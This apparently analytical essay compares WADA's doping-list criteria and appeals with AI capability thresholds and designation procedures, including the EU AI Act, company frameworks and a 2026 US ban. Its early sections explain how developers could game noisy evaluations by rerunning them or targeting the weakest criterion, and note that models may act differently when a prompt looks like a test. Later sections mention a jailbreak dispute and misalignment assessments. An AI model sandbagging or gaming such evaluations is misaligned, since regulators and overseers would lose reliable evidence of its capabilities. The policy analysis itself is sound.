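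A company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything by running a noisy test several times and relying on the lowest score. Suppose a dangerous model should exceed a threshold, but the test places it above the threshold only 80% of the time. A single run has a 20% chance of placing it below. With five runs, the chance that at least one does so rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring the company to report every run, or to use the highest score, would remove this advantage.

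Few companies have strong internal checks on such choices. Seven of the twelve in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies also weakened their commitments without explaining why, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

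These scores aren't evidence that any company has manipulated a test. An honest company's models can still behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a problem that doesn't arise in sport.

How tempted a company is to influence the results of a test depends on their consequences. A company that has to file a report if it finds a dangerous capability has little to lose by looking carefully, but if the finding would make it a crime to possess the model, as under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the company has a strong reason not to look at all.

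### Which tests are easiest to game

How a test combines its criteria affects how many of them an evader has to defeat. If a capability meets *m* criteria and the test requires *k*, it escapes designation only by meeting at most *k* − 1, so the evader has to defeat *m* − *k* + 1 of them.

| Rule | Criteria the capability meets | Criteria the evader must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1 | 1 |
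| All of five | 5 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 2 |
| Two of three | 2 | 1 |
| Any of six | 4 | 4 |

A test that requires a capability to meet every criterion is at least as easy to game as a single threshold, and often easier, because a company can target whichever criterion is easiest to game. Under OpenAI's test, a company could in principle keep a capability off its own list by never developing a good way to measure it. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had.

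Staying just under a threshold works best against tests that use only one. A developer that keeps training compute below the EU threshold avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate the model because of its test results or number of users. The developer would have to game those criteria too, and reducing the number of users costs money.

The table assumes that each criterion takes separate effort to defeat. If several of them rely on tests that the same company runs, one misleading set of results could defeat them all, and a composite test would offer little more protection than a single threshold. Composite tests are much harder to game when the evidence comes from different sources, such as chip records, outside evaluations and sales figures.

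New inventions cause more trouble for composite tests. A regulator can measure the training compute of a new kind of model immediately, but may need months to find out whether the model meets criteria about harm. The similarity clause reduces that delay in sport. The Commission's power to designate equivalent models could do the same for AI if the Commission had good tests for comparing models.

Exceptions apply after designation, so they matter about equally under any rule. But a rule that restricts many harmless things will need more exceptions, and each one is another opportunity for abuse. An any-of rule, which designates a capability if it meets any one criterion, is the hardest to evade by getting around its criteria, but it would probably push the most people towards its exceptions.

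## Is a vague criterion a defect or a safeguard?

The "spirit of sport" is by far the most criticized of WADA's three criteria. Critics think it lets WADA ban whatever it disapproves of. Defenders reply that any list of forbidden drugs depends on a view of what sport is for, and that WADA should state its view openly. Several AI rules contain terms that are nearly as vague, and many of the same arguments apply to them.

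### The case against the spirit of sport

Athletes can raise their red blood cell count by living at altitude, sleeping in a tent that simulates it, or injecting EPO. In a 2004 paper in the *British Journal of Sports Medicine*, the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Bennett Foddy and Matthew Clayton argued that there was no good reason to forbid only the injection. They thought that trying to improve oneself was part of the spirit of sport, and that sport should allow drugs that are safe enough.

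In 2006, WADA's ethics panel concluded that hypoxic tents violated the spirit of sport. The tents can also improve performance, so WADA could have banned them under its two-of-three rule, but its Executive Committee decided not to. The spirit-of-sport criterion therefore doesn't explain why WADA bans EPO but allows the tents.

Foddy and Savulescu later added that the test is circular. The Code at the time described doping as "fundamentally contrary to the spirit of sport". On their reading, any drug that WADA bans for the other two reasons automatically meets the third criterion, so requiring two criteria is pointless. McNamee (2012), in *The Spirit of Sport and the Medicalisation of Anti-Doping*, replies that they misquoted the Code by adding the word "all" before "doping", but agrees that removing the sentence would help.

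A narrower version of the charge still holds. Respect for rules is one of the values in the spirit of sport, but it can't be a reason to ban a drug, because taking the drug breaks a rule only after WADA has banned it.

Kayser, Mauron and Miah (2007), in *Current anti-doping policy*, attack the ideas of fairness and natural talent behind the criterion. They cite the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, an Olympic champion in 1964, whose family had a mutation that made their bodies unusually sensitive to EPO. His blood carried more oxygen than other men's through no effort of his own. Athletes from rich countries also have better doctors and equipment. Kayser and colleagues would allow doping under medical supervision, with drugs or doses developed for healthy athletes. They think doping can't be safe enough while the ban keeps it underground.

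Kayser (2018) recalls in *Ethical Aspects of Doping and Anti-Doping* that editors at *The Lancet* suggested the title "legalisation of performance-enhancing drugs" for the group's 2005 article, and that many readers wrongly thought it meant letting athletes take anything. The Enhanced Games have since brought a more permissive approach into the debate by explicitly allowing drugs such as testosterone and growth hormone, as Khan, Cox and colleagues (2026) note in *Foreword*.

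These arguments are about whether sport should ban doping at all. Someone can accept that talent is unearned and still want races to measure it. The cannabis objection applies more specifically to the vague criterion and is harder to answer. In 2012, a group of researchers led by the sociologist Ivan Waddington appealed to WADA to drop the "spirit of sport" criterion. In passages that McNamee quotes, they called it "nonsensical" to ban an athlete for a drug that doesn't improve performance, and accused WADA of using anti-doping rules to "police personal lifestyles".

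Geeraets makes the harshest accusation in *Ideology, doping and the spirit of sport* (2018), which argues that WADA appeals to the spirit of sport to ward off criticism and that its interest is in creating "a façade of justice". Such a claim about motives is hard to prove, but it is also hard to refute because WADA's expert group doesn't publish its deliberations. According to McNamee, WADA's defence is that publishing them might help people to dope. That is a fair reason to keep some pharmacology secret, but explaining why cannabis violates the spirit of sport wouldn't help anyone to dope.

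### The case for a judgement of value

McNamee belongs to the same research network as Waddington but declined to sign its appeal. He concedes that WADA's list of values is incomplete and unsystematic. Teamwork, for instance, neither encourages nor discourages doping. But he treats the list as an ideal that helps WADA choose what to ban, and thinks critics are wrong to expect a definition.

He argues that the other criteria are vague too. If health means that the body functions normally, a steroid that strains the heart is harmful. But some philosophers define health as the ability to achieve one's most important goals, and an athlete who wins a title with the same steroid might count as flourishing. Loland and McNamee (2019), in *The ‘Spirit of sport’, WADA’s Code Review*, find similar vagueness in rules that few people want to abolish. Football, for example, forbids pushing with excessive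 force, yet referees agree on most cases.

A vague rule can work, but only where people mostly agree on how to apply it. Two cardiologists who disagree about a steroid can describe a study that would resolve their disagreement, but it is hard to imagine a study that would settle whether cannabis is contrary to "fun and joy".

A better argument, from Loland and McNamee, is that a test based only on performance and health would be "too crude". Heavy training improves performance and can damage an athlete's health, so it would meet both criteria. WADA would presumably never ban training, since meeting the criteria only makes something eligible for the list. But somebody would still have to decide to leave it off, and that decision would have to rely on a view of what sport should be like. Deleting the spirit of sport from the Code would leave that judgement in place and make it harder to see.

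Lopez Frias (2019), in *Unnatural Technology in a “Natural” Practice*, calls the "spirit of sport" criterion arguably the most fundamental of WADA's three, because WADA uses it to justify its whole mission. McNamee fears that without it, doping would become imprudent rather than unethical. This seems overstated, because an athlete who secretly breaks a shared rule is cheating, whatever the reason for the rule.

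Some defenders have tried to make the criterion clearer. Loland and McNamee propose replacing the list of values with two aims, protecting athletes and preserving the integrity of competition. They hope that people with very different moral outlooks could accept these aims, each for their own reasons. *Neurostimulation, doping, and the spirit of sport* discusses a test that Imperatori and colleagues developed for mild electrical stimulation of the brain. An enhancement passes only if, among other things, the method is safe enough and the athlete still has to work hard to improve.

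Both proposals are easier to apply than a dozen unranked values, but neither removes the hard cases. Athletes on steroids also work hard, and much of the drugs' benefit comes from the extra training they make possible. The bioethicist Thomas Murray, who chaired WADA's panel on altitude tents, doesn't expect a final answer. *Good Sport by Thomas H Murray* (Ray, 2021) quotes him calling the problem of grey areas "an enduring tension" that needs continual attention.

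### The change WADA almost made

WADA came close to limiting the criterion when it revised the Code between 2011 and 2013. A draft that McNamee quotes would have required a substance to have the potential to enhance performance and to meet one of the other two criteria. This would have excluded only one combination that the two-of-three rule allows, a health risk together with a violation of the spirit of sport. WADA later relied on that combination to keep cannabis on the list.

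The draft rule would have been somewhat more lenient than the two-of-three rule. If each criterion independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, the draft rule would make 77% of the substances that deserve a ban eligible for one, along with 7% of those that don't. The two-of-three rule would make 90% and 10% eligible, respectively.

Loland and McNamee describe the proposal as deleting the spirit of sport criterion altogether, but the draft kept it as an alternative to a health risk. Either version would have stopped WADA from banning a recreational drug without finding that it could help an athlete.

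Many of the officials who enforce anti-doping rules seem to have wanted this. McNamee reports confidential interviews from EPOCH, a European research project on human enhancement, in which only a minority of 12 heads of European anti-doping agencies strongly favoured keeping cannabis on the list. One complained that WADA's definition of doping was so broad "that it could cover anything and everything". Another called the draft a good compromise because a substance would have to improve performance to be banned. A representative of an athletes' union told McNamee that athletes who used marijuana hurt their teammates more than their competitors, and recommended rehabilitation over punishment.

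Twelve interviews, mostly about one drug, don't establish what officials thought of the criterion in general, but they do suggest that philosophers weren't the only people who objected to it. The criterion also affected a fair number of athletes. WADA's figures for 2011 include 445 positive tests for cannabinoids, the third-largest category.

The change survived the first two rounds of the review, but WADA dropped it in the last. Pressure from governments, which pay half of WADA's costs, is a likely explanation. McNamee thinks they wanted to show their disapproval of cannabis. WADA also raised the urine limit for cannabis tenfold in 2013, which probably made the old rule easier to accept.

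### Drugs for high altitude

*High altitude, enhancement, and the 'spirit of sport'* (2023) proposes a test that requires a substance to meet all three criteria, which is stricter than WADA's abandoned draft. Its main examples are acetazolamide and dexamethasone, which prevent altitude sickness, a condition that can be fatal. The Wilderness Medical Society recommends acetazolamide for travellers at moderate or high risk, and dexamethasone for those who can't take it. WADA bans acetazolamide at all times and dexamethasone only in competition.

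The paper accepts that the drugs may improve performance but argues that on a high mountain they meet neither of the other criteria. A health risk should count only if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, and at altitude the benefit is larger. Any argument that the drugs violate the spirit of sport would also apply to bottled oxygen, which climbers may use.

Acetazolamide is a weaker example than it looks because it is a diuretic, which WADA can ban as a masking agent without applying the three criteria. Dexamethasone is a better example, although an athlete who needs it can apply for an exemption.

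Under the proposed test, a drug wouldn't count as an enhancement if it only restored athletes to their normal ability after the environment had lowered it. A drug would violate the spirit of sport only if it undermined the athlete's achievement, which the paper defines as success explained mainly by ability. Each kind of competition would have its own list.

A single idea is easier to apply than a long list of values, but this one may permit too much. The paper considers a mathematician who takes the stimulant Adderall to stay awake while finishing a proof. The proof is still an achievement, because the drug would be useless to someone without mathematical ability. By the same reasoning, a cyclist who wins the Tour de France on EPO has also achieved something, since an ordinary person on EPO wouldn't win. The paper avoids this result for steroids in baseball by making what counts as the main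 explanation of a success depend on the sport's interests and purposes. That is sensible, but it requires the same judgement that the new criterion was supposed to simplify.

Requiring all three criteria would also prevent WADA from banning a powerful drug with no health risk. Anyone who objects to harmless gene transfer in sport would have to reject this test.

### Vague terms in AI rules

The effect of a vague criterion depends on whether a rule requires all of its criteria or just one. OpenAI requires a capability to meet all five of its criteria, so a vague one mainly gives the company a way to leave a capability off the list. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act requires only one trait, so a vague trait can cover systems that the sponsors never had in mind.

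"Severe" is one of OpenAI's clearer terms because the company defines it by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. People can still disagree about whether a route to that much harm is plausible.

"Net new" is more flexible, because whether a harm qualifies depends on how someone describes it. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before 2021, so email fraud in general isn't net new. But a campaign that researches a million people and writes each of them a convincing personal letter, for a few thousand dollars, is net new, because the same criminals couldn't have run it in 2021. OpenAI's definition refers to scale, cost and the type of attacker, which favours describing the harm in this much detail, but it doesn't specify how much cheaper or larger an attack has to become.

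The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act is vaguer than either. It covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and have a "significant impact" on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or "society as a whole". A company could argue for years about what this includes, but it seldom needs to because of the compute presumption, so the vague definition matters mostly in disputed cases.

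The American bill's wording causes more trouble. It describes precursor traits in general terms as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. That phrase would add little if courts treated the list as complete, but if they treated the six as examples, almost any improvement in memory, planning or programming could qualify.

The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. A prosecutor might therefore argue that a model qualifies if it automates even a small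 part of the work. The bill also doesn't define "recursive self-improvement", the danger that Casar has since emphasised.

### Fair notice and prison

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court held that this test was too uncertain because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then guess whether it was risky enough.

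A court deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would also be guessing, and about something much harder to predict than a burglary. But unlike the law in *Johnson*, the bill would require prosecutors to prove something about a real system, and the Court said that it didn't doubt laws that apply a risk standard to real conduct. Recklessness also usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an engineer with no reason to suspect that a model had a forbidden trait would have a defence. The bill might survive a challenge on these grounds, but an engineer facing up to 20 years in prison would still have to guess what "greatly" means.

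Athletes rarely face this problem, even though the spirit of sport is vaguer than anything in the bill. WADA interprets the criterion before it publishes the list, so athletes only have to check whether a drug is on it. In 1995, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned a doping penalty against an American shooter named Quigley because the federation's rules were unclear, and wrote that rules affecting athletes' careers "must be predictable". The list's similarity clauses are an exception, and have led to disputes like the one over María Luisa Calle Williams's migraine medicine.

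Vague criminal laws also give governments power over companies they dislike. If most leading models arguably have a forbidden trait, a government could choose which developers to prosecute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls it too broad and naive about how hard AI is to measure, and warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules".

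### Acting too late or becoming outdated

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on catastrophic AI has to apply before the harm occurs, rather than wait for clearer evidence of it. Other laws already work that way. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in.

The bill partly follows this advice by banning traits that come before superintelligence. But it defines those traits by what they could lead to, so the definition still depends on the uncertain outcome. The post favours thresholds as exact as those in nuclear agreements, such as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It offers its own examples for AI, such as systematic deception and the ability to acquire resources at scale, only as illustrations. They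 are far less exact, and nobody yet has a unit for measuring deception.

Precise thresholds also become outdated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would cap training compute at exact numbers of FLOP. They acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective. The treaty would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence. This rule is much vaguer, but it would still apply if developers found a way to make dangerous systems with less compute.

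The post's comparison with tax avoidance supports this combination better than it supports precision. According to the post, large companies use elaborate structures to stay just within the law while avoiding most of the tax they would otherwise owe. But tax law is full of exact thresholds, which make avoidance easier. Britain responded in 2013 with a deliberately general rule against abusive arrangements, which is much harder for a tax adviser to plan around than a number. The rule covers schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

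### When vagueness does harm

| Term | Can it put something on the list by itself? | Who interprets it first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit of sport | No, it needs one other criterion | WADA, before the ban begins | A ban on a named substance or class |
| Net new (OpenAI) | No, but it can keep a capability off | OpenAI | Testing, and safeguards for capable models |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Sometimes, below the compute threshold | The European Commission | Extra duties, with fines for violations |
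| Greatly accelerate (US bill) | Yes | The developer, at its own risk | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

A vague term does the most damage when it can decide a case alone and misreading it is punished with prison. "Greatly accelerate" meets both conditions. The "spirit of sport" criterion usually meets neither, but it comes close to deciding a case alone when the other criterion is weak or overlaps with it, as in WADA's decision on cannabis.

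Courts can clarify a vague term over time, but AI may change too quickly for this to help. "Generally applicable" is a much milder phrase from the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), its meaning will probably stay unclear for some years, until courts have ruled on it. A developer might release several generations of models in that time.

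Regulators can interpret the vague term themselves before anyone acts on it. Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre under which companies could develop more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they have sufficient alignment, control and oversight. "Sufficient" is no more precise than "greatly". But a developer who misjudged it would be refused and could apply again with better evidence, whereas under the bill the same mistake could be a crime. The authority could also respond to a danger that nobody had thought to list, which is the main reason to have a vague criterion.

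## Who decides, on what evidence, and who can challenge the decision?

WADA writes the listing criteria and decides whether a substance meets them. Article 4.3.3 of the Code makes its decisions final. According to WADA's comparison of the 2021 and 2027 texts, the article covers the decision to list a substance, the class it belongs to, whether it is banned at all times or only in competition, and whether it counts as specified or as a substance of abuse. Nobody can challenge these decisions, even by arguing that the substance doesn't improve performance, endanger health or violate the spirit of sport.

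### What an athlete can still argue

Athletes have had to argue on other grounds, and they have sometimes won at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. María Luisa Calle Williams got her Olympic medal back by arguing that her migraine medicine wasn't on WADA's list of banned substances. Because WADA hadn't named the drug, it had made no final decision about it, and the arbitrators could apply the criteria themselves.

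An athlete can also argue about fault. In Zach Lund's case, the judges thought he was honest and were uneasy that nobody had objected to his declared use of finasteride, so they banned him for one year instead of the standard two. But they couldn't reconsider whether the drug belonged on the list.

Athletes can also challenge laboratory limits. Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier, tested positive for growth hormone in 2011 and got a three-year ban. The court overturned the ban in 2013 because the skiing federation hadn't shown that the limit separating natural from doped samples was reliable, although the judges saw many signs that he had taken the hormone. The Code now presumes that limits approved by WADA are scientifically valid, but an athlete who notifies WADA first can try to rebut the presumption.

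The court will examine whether a measurement is reliable but not whether the drug works, even though the second point is often the weaker part of WADA's case.

Athletes can also challenge anti-doping rules in public courts, at least in Europe. Two long-distance swimmers, David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, argued that the limit for the steroid nandrolone was so low that it broke European competition law. In 2006, the European Court of Justice held that anti-doping rules must be proportionate, but found that the swimmers hadn't shown the limit was too low, given what scientists knew when sports authorities set it. In 2025, the same court held that national courts in the EU must be able to check sports arbitration awards against basic principles of EU law. An athlete could try to challenge a listing this way, but would probably need much better evidence than most athletes can afford.

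Decisions about therapeutic use exemptions are much easier to challenge. If an international federation refuses to recognise an exemption from an athlete's national agency, the athlete or the agency has 21 days to take the matter to WADA. The athlete can usually appeal the final decision to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. An unreasonably long delay in deciding counts as a refusal, so the athlete can appeal that too.

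### The new evidence wording

From January 2027, the performance and health criteria no longer require "medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience". WADA decides whether they are met, as it does for the spirit of sport criterion, but it must first consult its Prohibited List Expert Advisory Group.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) says it made this change to clarify the existing position. Its summary of the second draft, *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, states that nobody has ever been able to challenge a listing, and that the change makes clear that WADA also determines "whether a substance or method meets any of these criteria".

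That is mostly right legally, because the 2021 Code already let WADA decide in its sole discretion, and an evidence requirement is hard to enforce if no court can ask to see the evidence. But under the old wording, critics who thought WADA had too little evidence on meldonium, for example, could point to the Code's own evidence requirement. Under the new wording, WADA meets the requirement once it has consulted its experts and decided, whatever they told it.

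The change could matter more for drugs that the list doesn't name. In the Calle Williams case, the judges had to decide whether an unlisted drug met two criteria. If a drug now meets a criterion only when WADA has determined that it does, a tribunal may have to wait for WADA's determination or accept one made during the case.

WADA kept the old wording for masking agents, so it must still determine that scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience shows that a drug can hide doping. The Code is therefore now more explicit about the evidence needed to list a masking agent than about the evidence needed to list a steroid.

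### The case for and against a final list

The best argument for finality is consistency. If athletes could dispute the listing, every positive test could lead to a dispute about pharmacology. One panel might decide that a drug doesn't help tennis players, while another decides from the same studies that it does help cyclists. Athletes with expensive lawyers would win more often. No one could be sure what was banned until the last appeal was over.

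Heuberger's review found few trials, so WADA would also lose many of these cases if it had to prove that each drug works. Defenders of finality can argue that this would allow dangerous drugs merely because they are hard to study. Critics can argue that the shortage of trials makes outside review badly needed.

WADA's yearly consultation on the list is also open to "other interested Persons", so an athlete can object before a ban starts, but the Code doesn't require WADA to answer the objection.

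The consistency argument is strong against challenges in individual doping cases but much weaker against a single challenge to the listing itself, which one panel of scientists and lawyers would decide for everybody. WADA could limit such challenges to the first few months after it publishes the list, or to cases with new evidence. Athletes who had already tested positive would gain from a challenge only if the drug came off the list, and the Code already lets athletes apply for a shorter ban if WADA has since removed the drug they were banned for.

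WADA's 2027 Code requires an anti-doping organisation to ask an independent expert for an opinion before dropping certain positive cases, but there is no equivalent requirement for the Prohibited List. The idea of expert review came from a report by Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor who examined WADA's handling of positive tests by Chinese swimmers.

### Designation and appeal in the European Union

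The AI Act gives a model's provider several chances to object. The provider can first do so when notifying the European Commission that the model exceeds the compute threshold, by contesting the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments".

For models below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the stricter class. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.

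An alert can also correct a failure to designate a dangerous model, which an appeal is not suited to do. A company will contest a decision to restrict its model, but it has no reason to contest a decision to leave the model alone. The panel gives someone outside the Commission and the company a formal way to argue for designation. WADA's experts can also recommend additions to its list, but they work within WADA.

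A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. Six months is short for a regulator, but a company might have replaced the model by then. The wait also seems unnecessary when a provider has decisive new evidence after a few weeks.

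The Commission must give reasons for its decisions and must normally hear a provider before acting against it. The provider has about two months to challenge a decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The judges usually allow the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether it got the facts right, considered the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning.

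The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large digital platforms, gives some idea of how this will work because it uses almost the same language. Platforms above certain thresholds are presumed to be "gatekeepers", but can present substantiated arguments that they are an exception. Apple persuaded the Commission in 2024 that its iMessage service shouldn't be on the list. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to persuade the Commission and went to court. It argued, among other things, that its high market value came mainly from its business in China. The General Court fast-tracked the case and dismissed it in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance filed it.

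The Apple case shows that a presumption can be rebutted in practice. But a full court case takes about eight months at best, so a company with a new model will often care more about persuading the Commission at the start than about winning in court.

### Companies and their outside assessors

The people who decide whether an AI company's model has reached a threshold work for that company, which wants to release the model. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided under the version of its policy used until February 2026. These people usually know more about the model than any regulator does, but they also have the strongest reason to find that it is below the threshold.

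The companies have recently given outsiders more access. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff from the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

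METR's first reports suggest that assessors with this kind of access are willing to disagree with the company. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting on goals their developers didn't intend). METR thought the claim was probably true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. In November, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Five days after METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's estimate may not have prompted the announcement.

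Outsiders still can't check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but the company being assessed decided what to redact.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's independence and power. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visits, and their regulator can restrict the bank's business. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and METR can't designate a capability as dangerous. Its main power is to publish, which has an effect only if customers, investors or governments take notice.

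### The American ban on two models

The United States has restricted AI models without using a published test. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably tell users apart by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

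Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the government can impose an export licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, with no draft for the public to comment on. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

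Commerce gave no specific reasons in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The only evidence it had received was verbal, and the jailbreak described involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

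The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the technique could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

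An independent tester could have settled part of this dispute fairly quickly by running the same task on Fable and on its competitors. If the others had done just as well, banning Fable alone would have achieved little. OpenAI's "net new" criterion involves nearly the same comparison, but Commerce had no published criterion that required it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted every foreign national. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

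A bigger problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The customer receives answers but never the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can distil much of a model's ability from its answers. But the rules for ordinary software don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds a stronger argument for controlling particular dangerous outputs, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That argument would still not obviously justify cutting off people who use the model for harmless tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

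No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after the government lifted the ban. The case would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that an agency exceeded its powers.

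### How the ban ended

Commerce first relaxed the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that there were around 100 of these organisations, all American and all running or defending critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

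Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models, and to look for and address security risks. Commerce didn't publish the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer in those 18 days or officials simply got the cooperation they wanted.

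The ban ended much sooner than a WADA listing or an EU designation would have. But it ended through negotiation, which favours companies that the government needs and wants to deal with, so a small developer might have waited much longer.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and Fortune (2026) notes that the benchmarks for that decision may be classified.

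The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban on Anthropic's models made the review voluntary in name only. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government approved a wider release less than two weeks later. OpenAI might have agreed even without the ban, since it was already discussing its plans with officials. Still, any company that receives such a request now knows that its models could be banned if it refuses.

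The administration finished the framework by August and has no plans to publish it. It covers only closed models, which companies submit voluntarily, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It agreed to narrow its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

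Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list of what the government withheld. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model early, and the government says it drew these names from confidential customer lists. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cites for the framework's legal authority and withheld partly as legal advice. It withheld the framework on national security grounds, among others, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage".

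There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could learn which abilities to look for from a detailed cyber benchmark, and whom to target from a list of partners. Those reasons apply much less to the legal authority, the procedure for deciding whether a model is covered, or what a company can do if it disagrees. WADA also keeps its experts' discussions private, but it publishes its criteria and its Prohibited List.

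### What each procedure offers

| Decision | Published reasons | Standard of evidence | Right of reply | Route off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADA listing | Usually a sentence or two | Two of three criteria, as WADA determines | Comments beforehand, but no appeal | WADA's yearly revision |
| EU designation | Reasons to the provider, and a public list of models | Seven factors below the threshold; above it, the provider must substantiate its case | A hearing, then the EU courts | Reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
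| OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds | Company and assessor reports, with redactions | The company's judgement of its own and others' tests | Assessors can publish disagreements but can't reverse a decision | The company's own review |
| US ban of June 2026 | No specific reasons | None stated | None beforehand, and limited review in court | Negotiation with the government |
| US testing framework | Withheld | Benchmarks that may be classified | Not public | Not public |

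The EU's procedure is clearly the fairest to the company, but it is slow. The need for speed is the best argument for what the United States did. If a model really could make a cyber weapon work, it would be unreasonable for officials to spend two months consulting while anyone with a subscription could use it.

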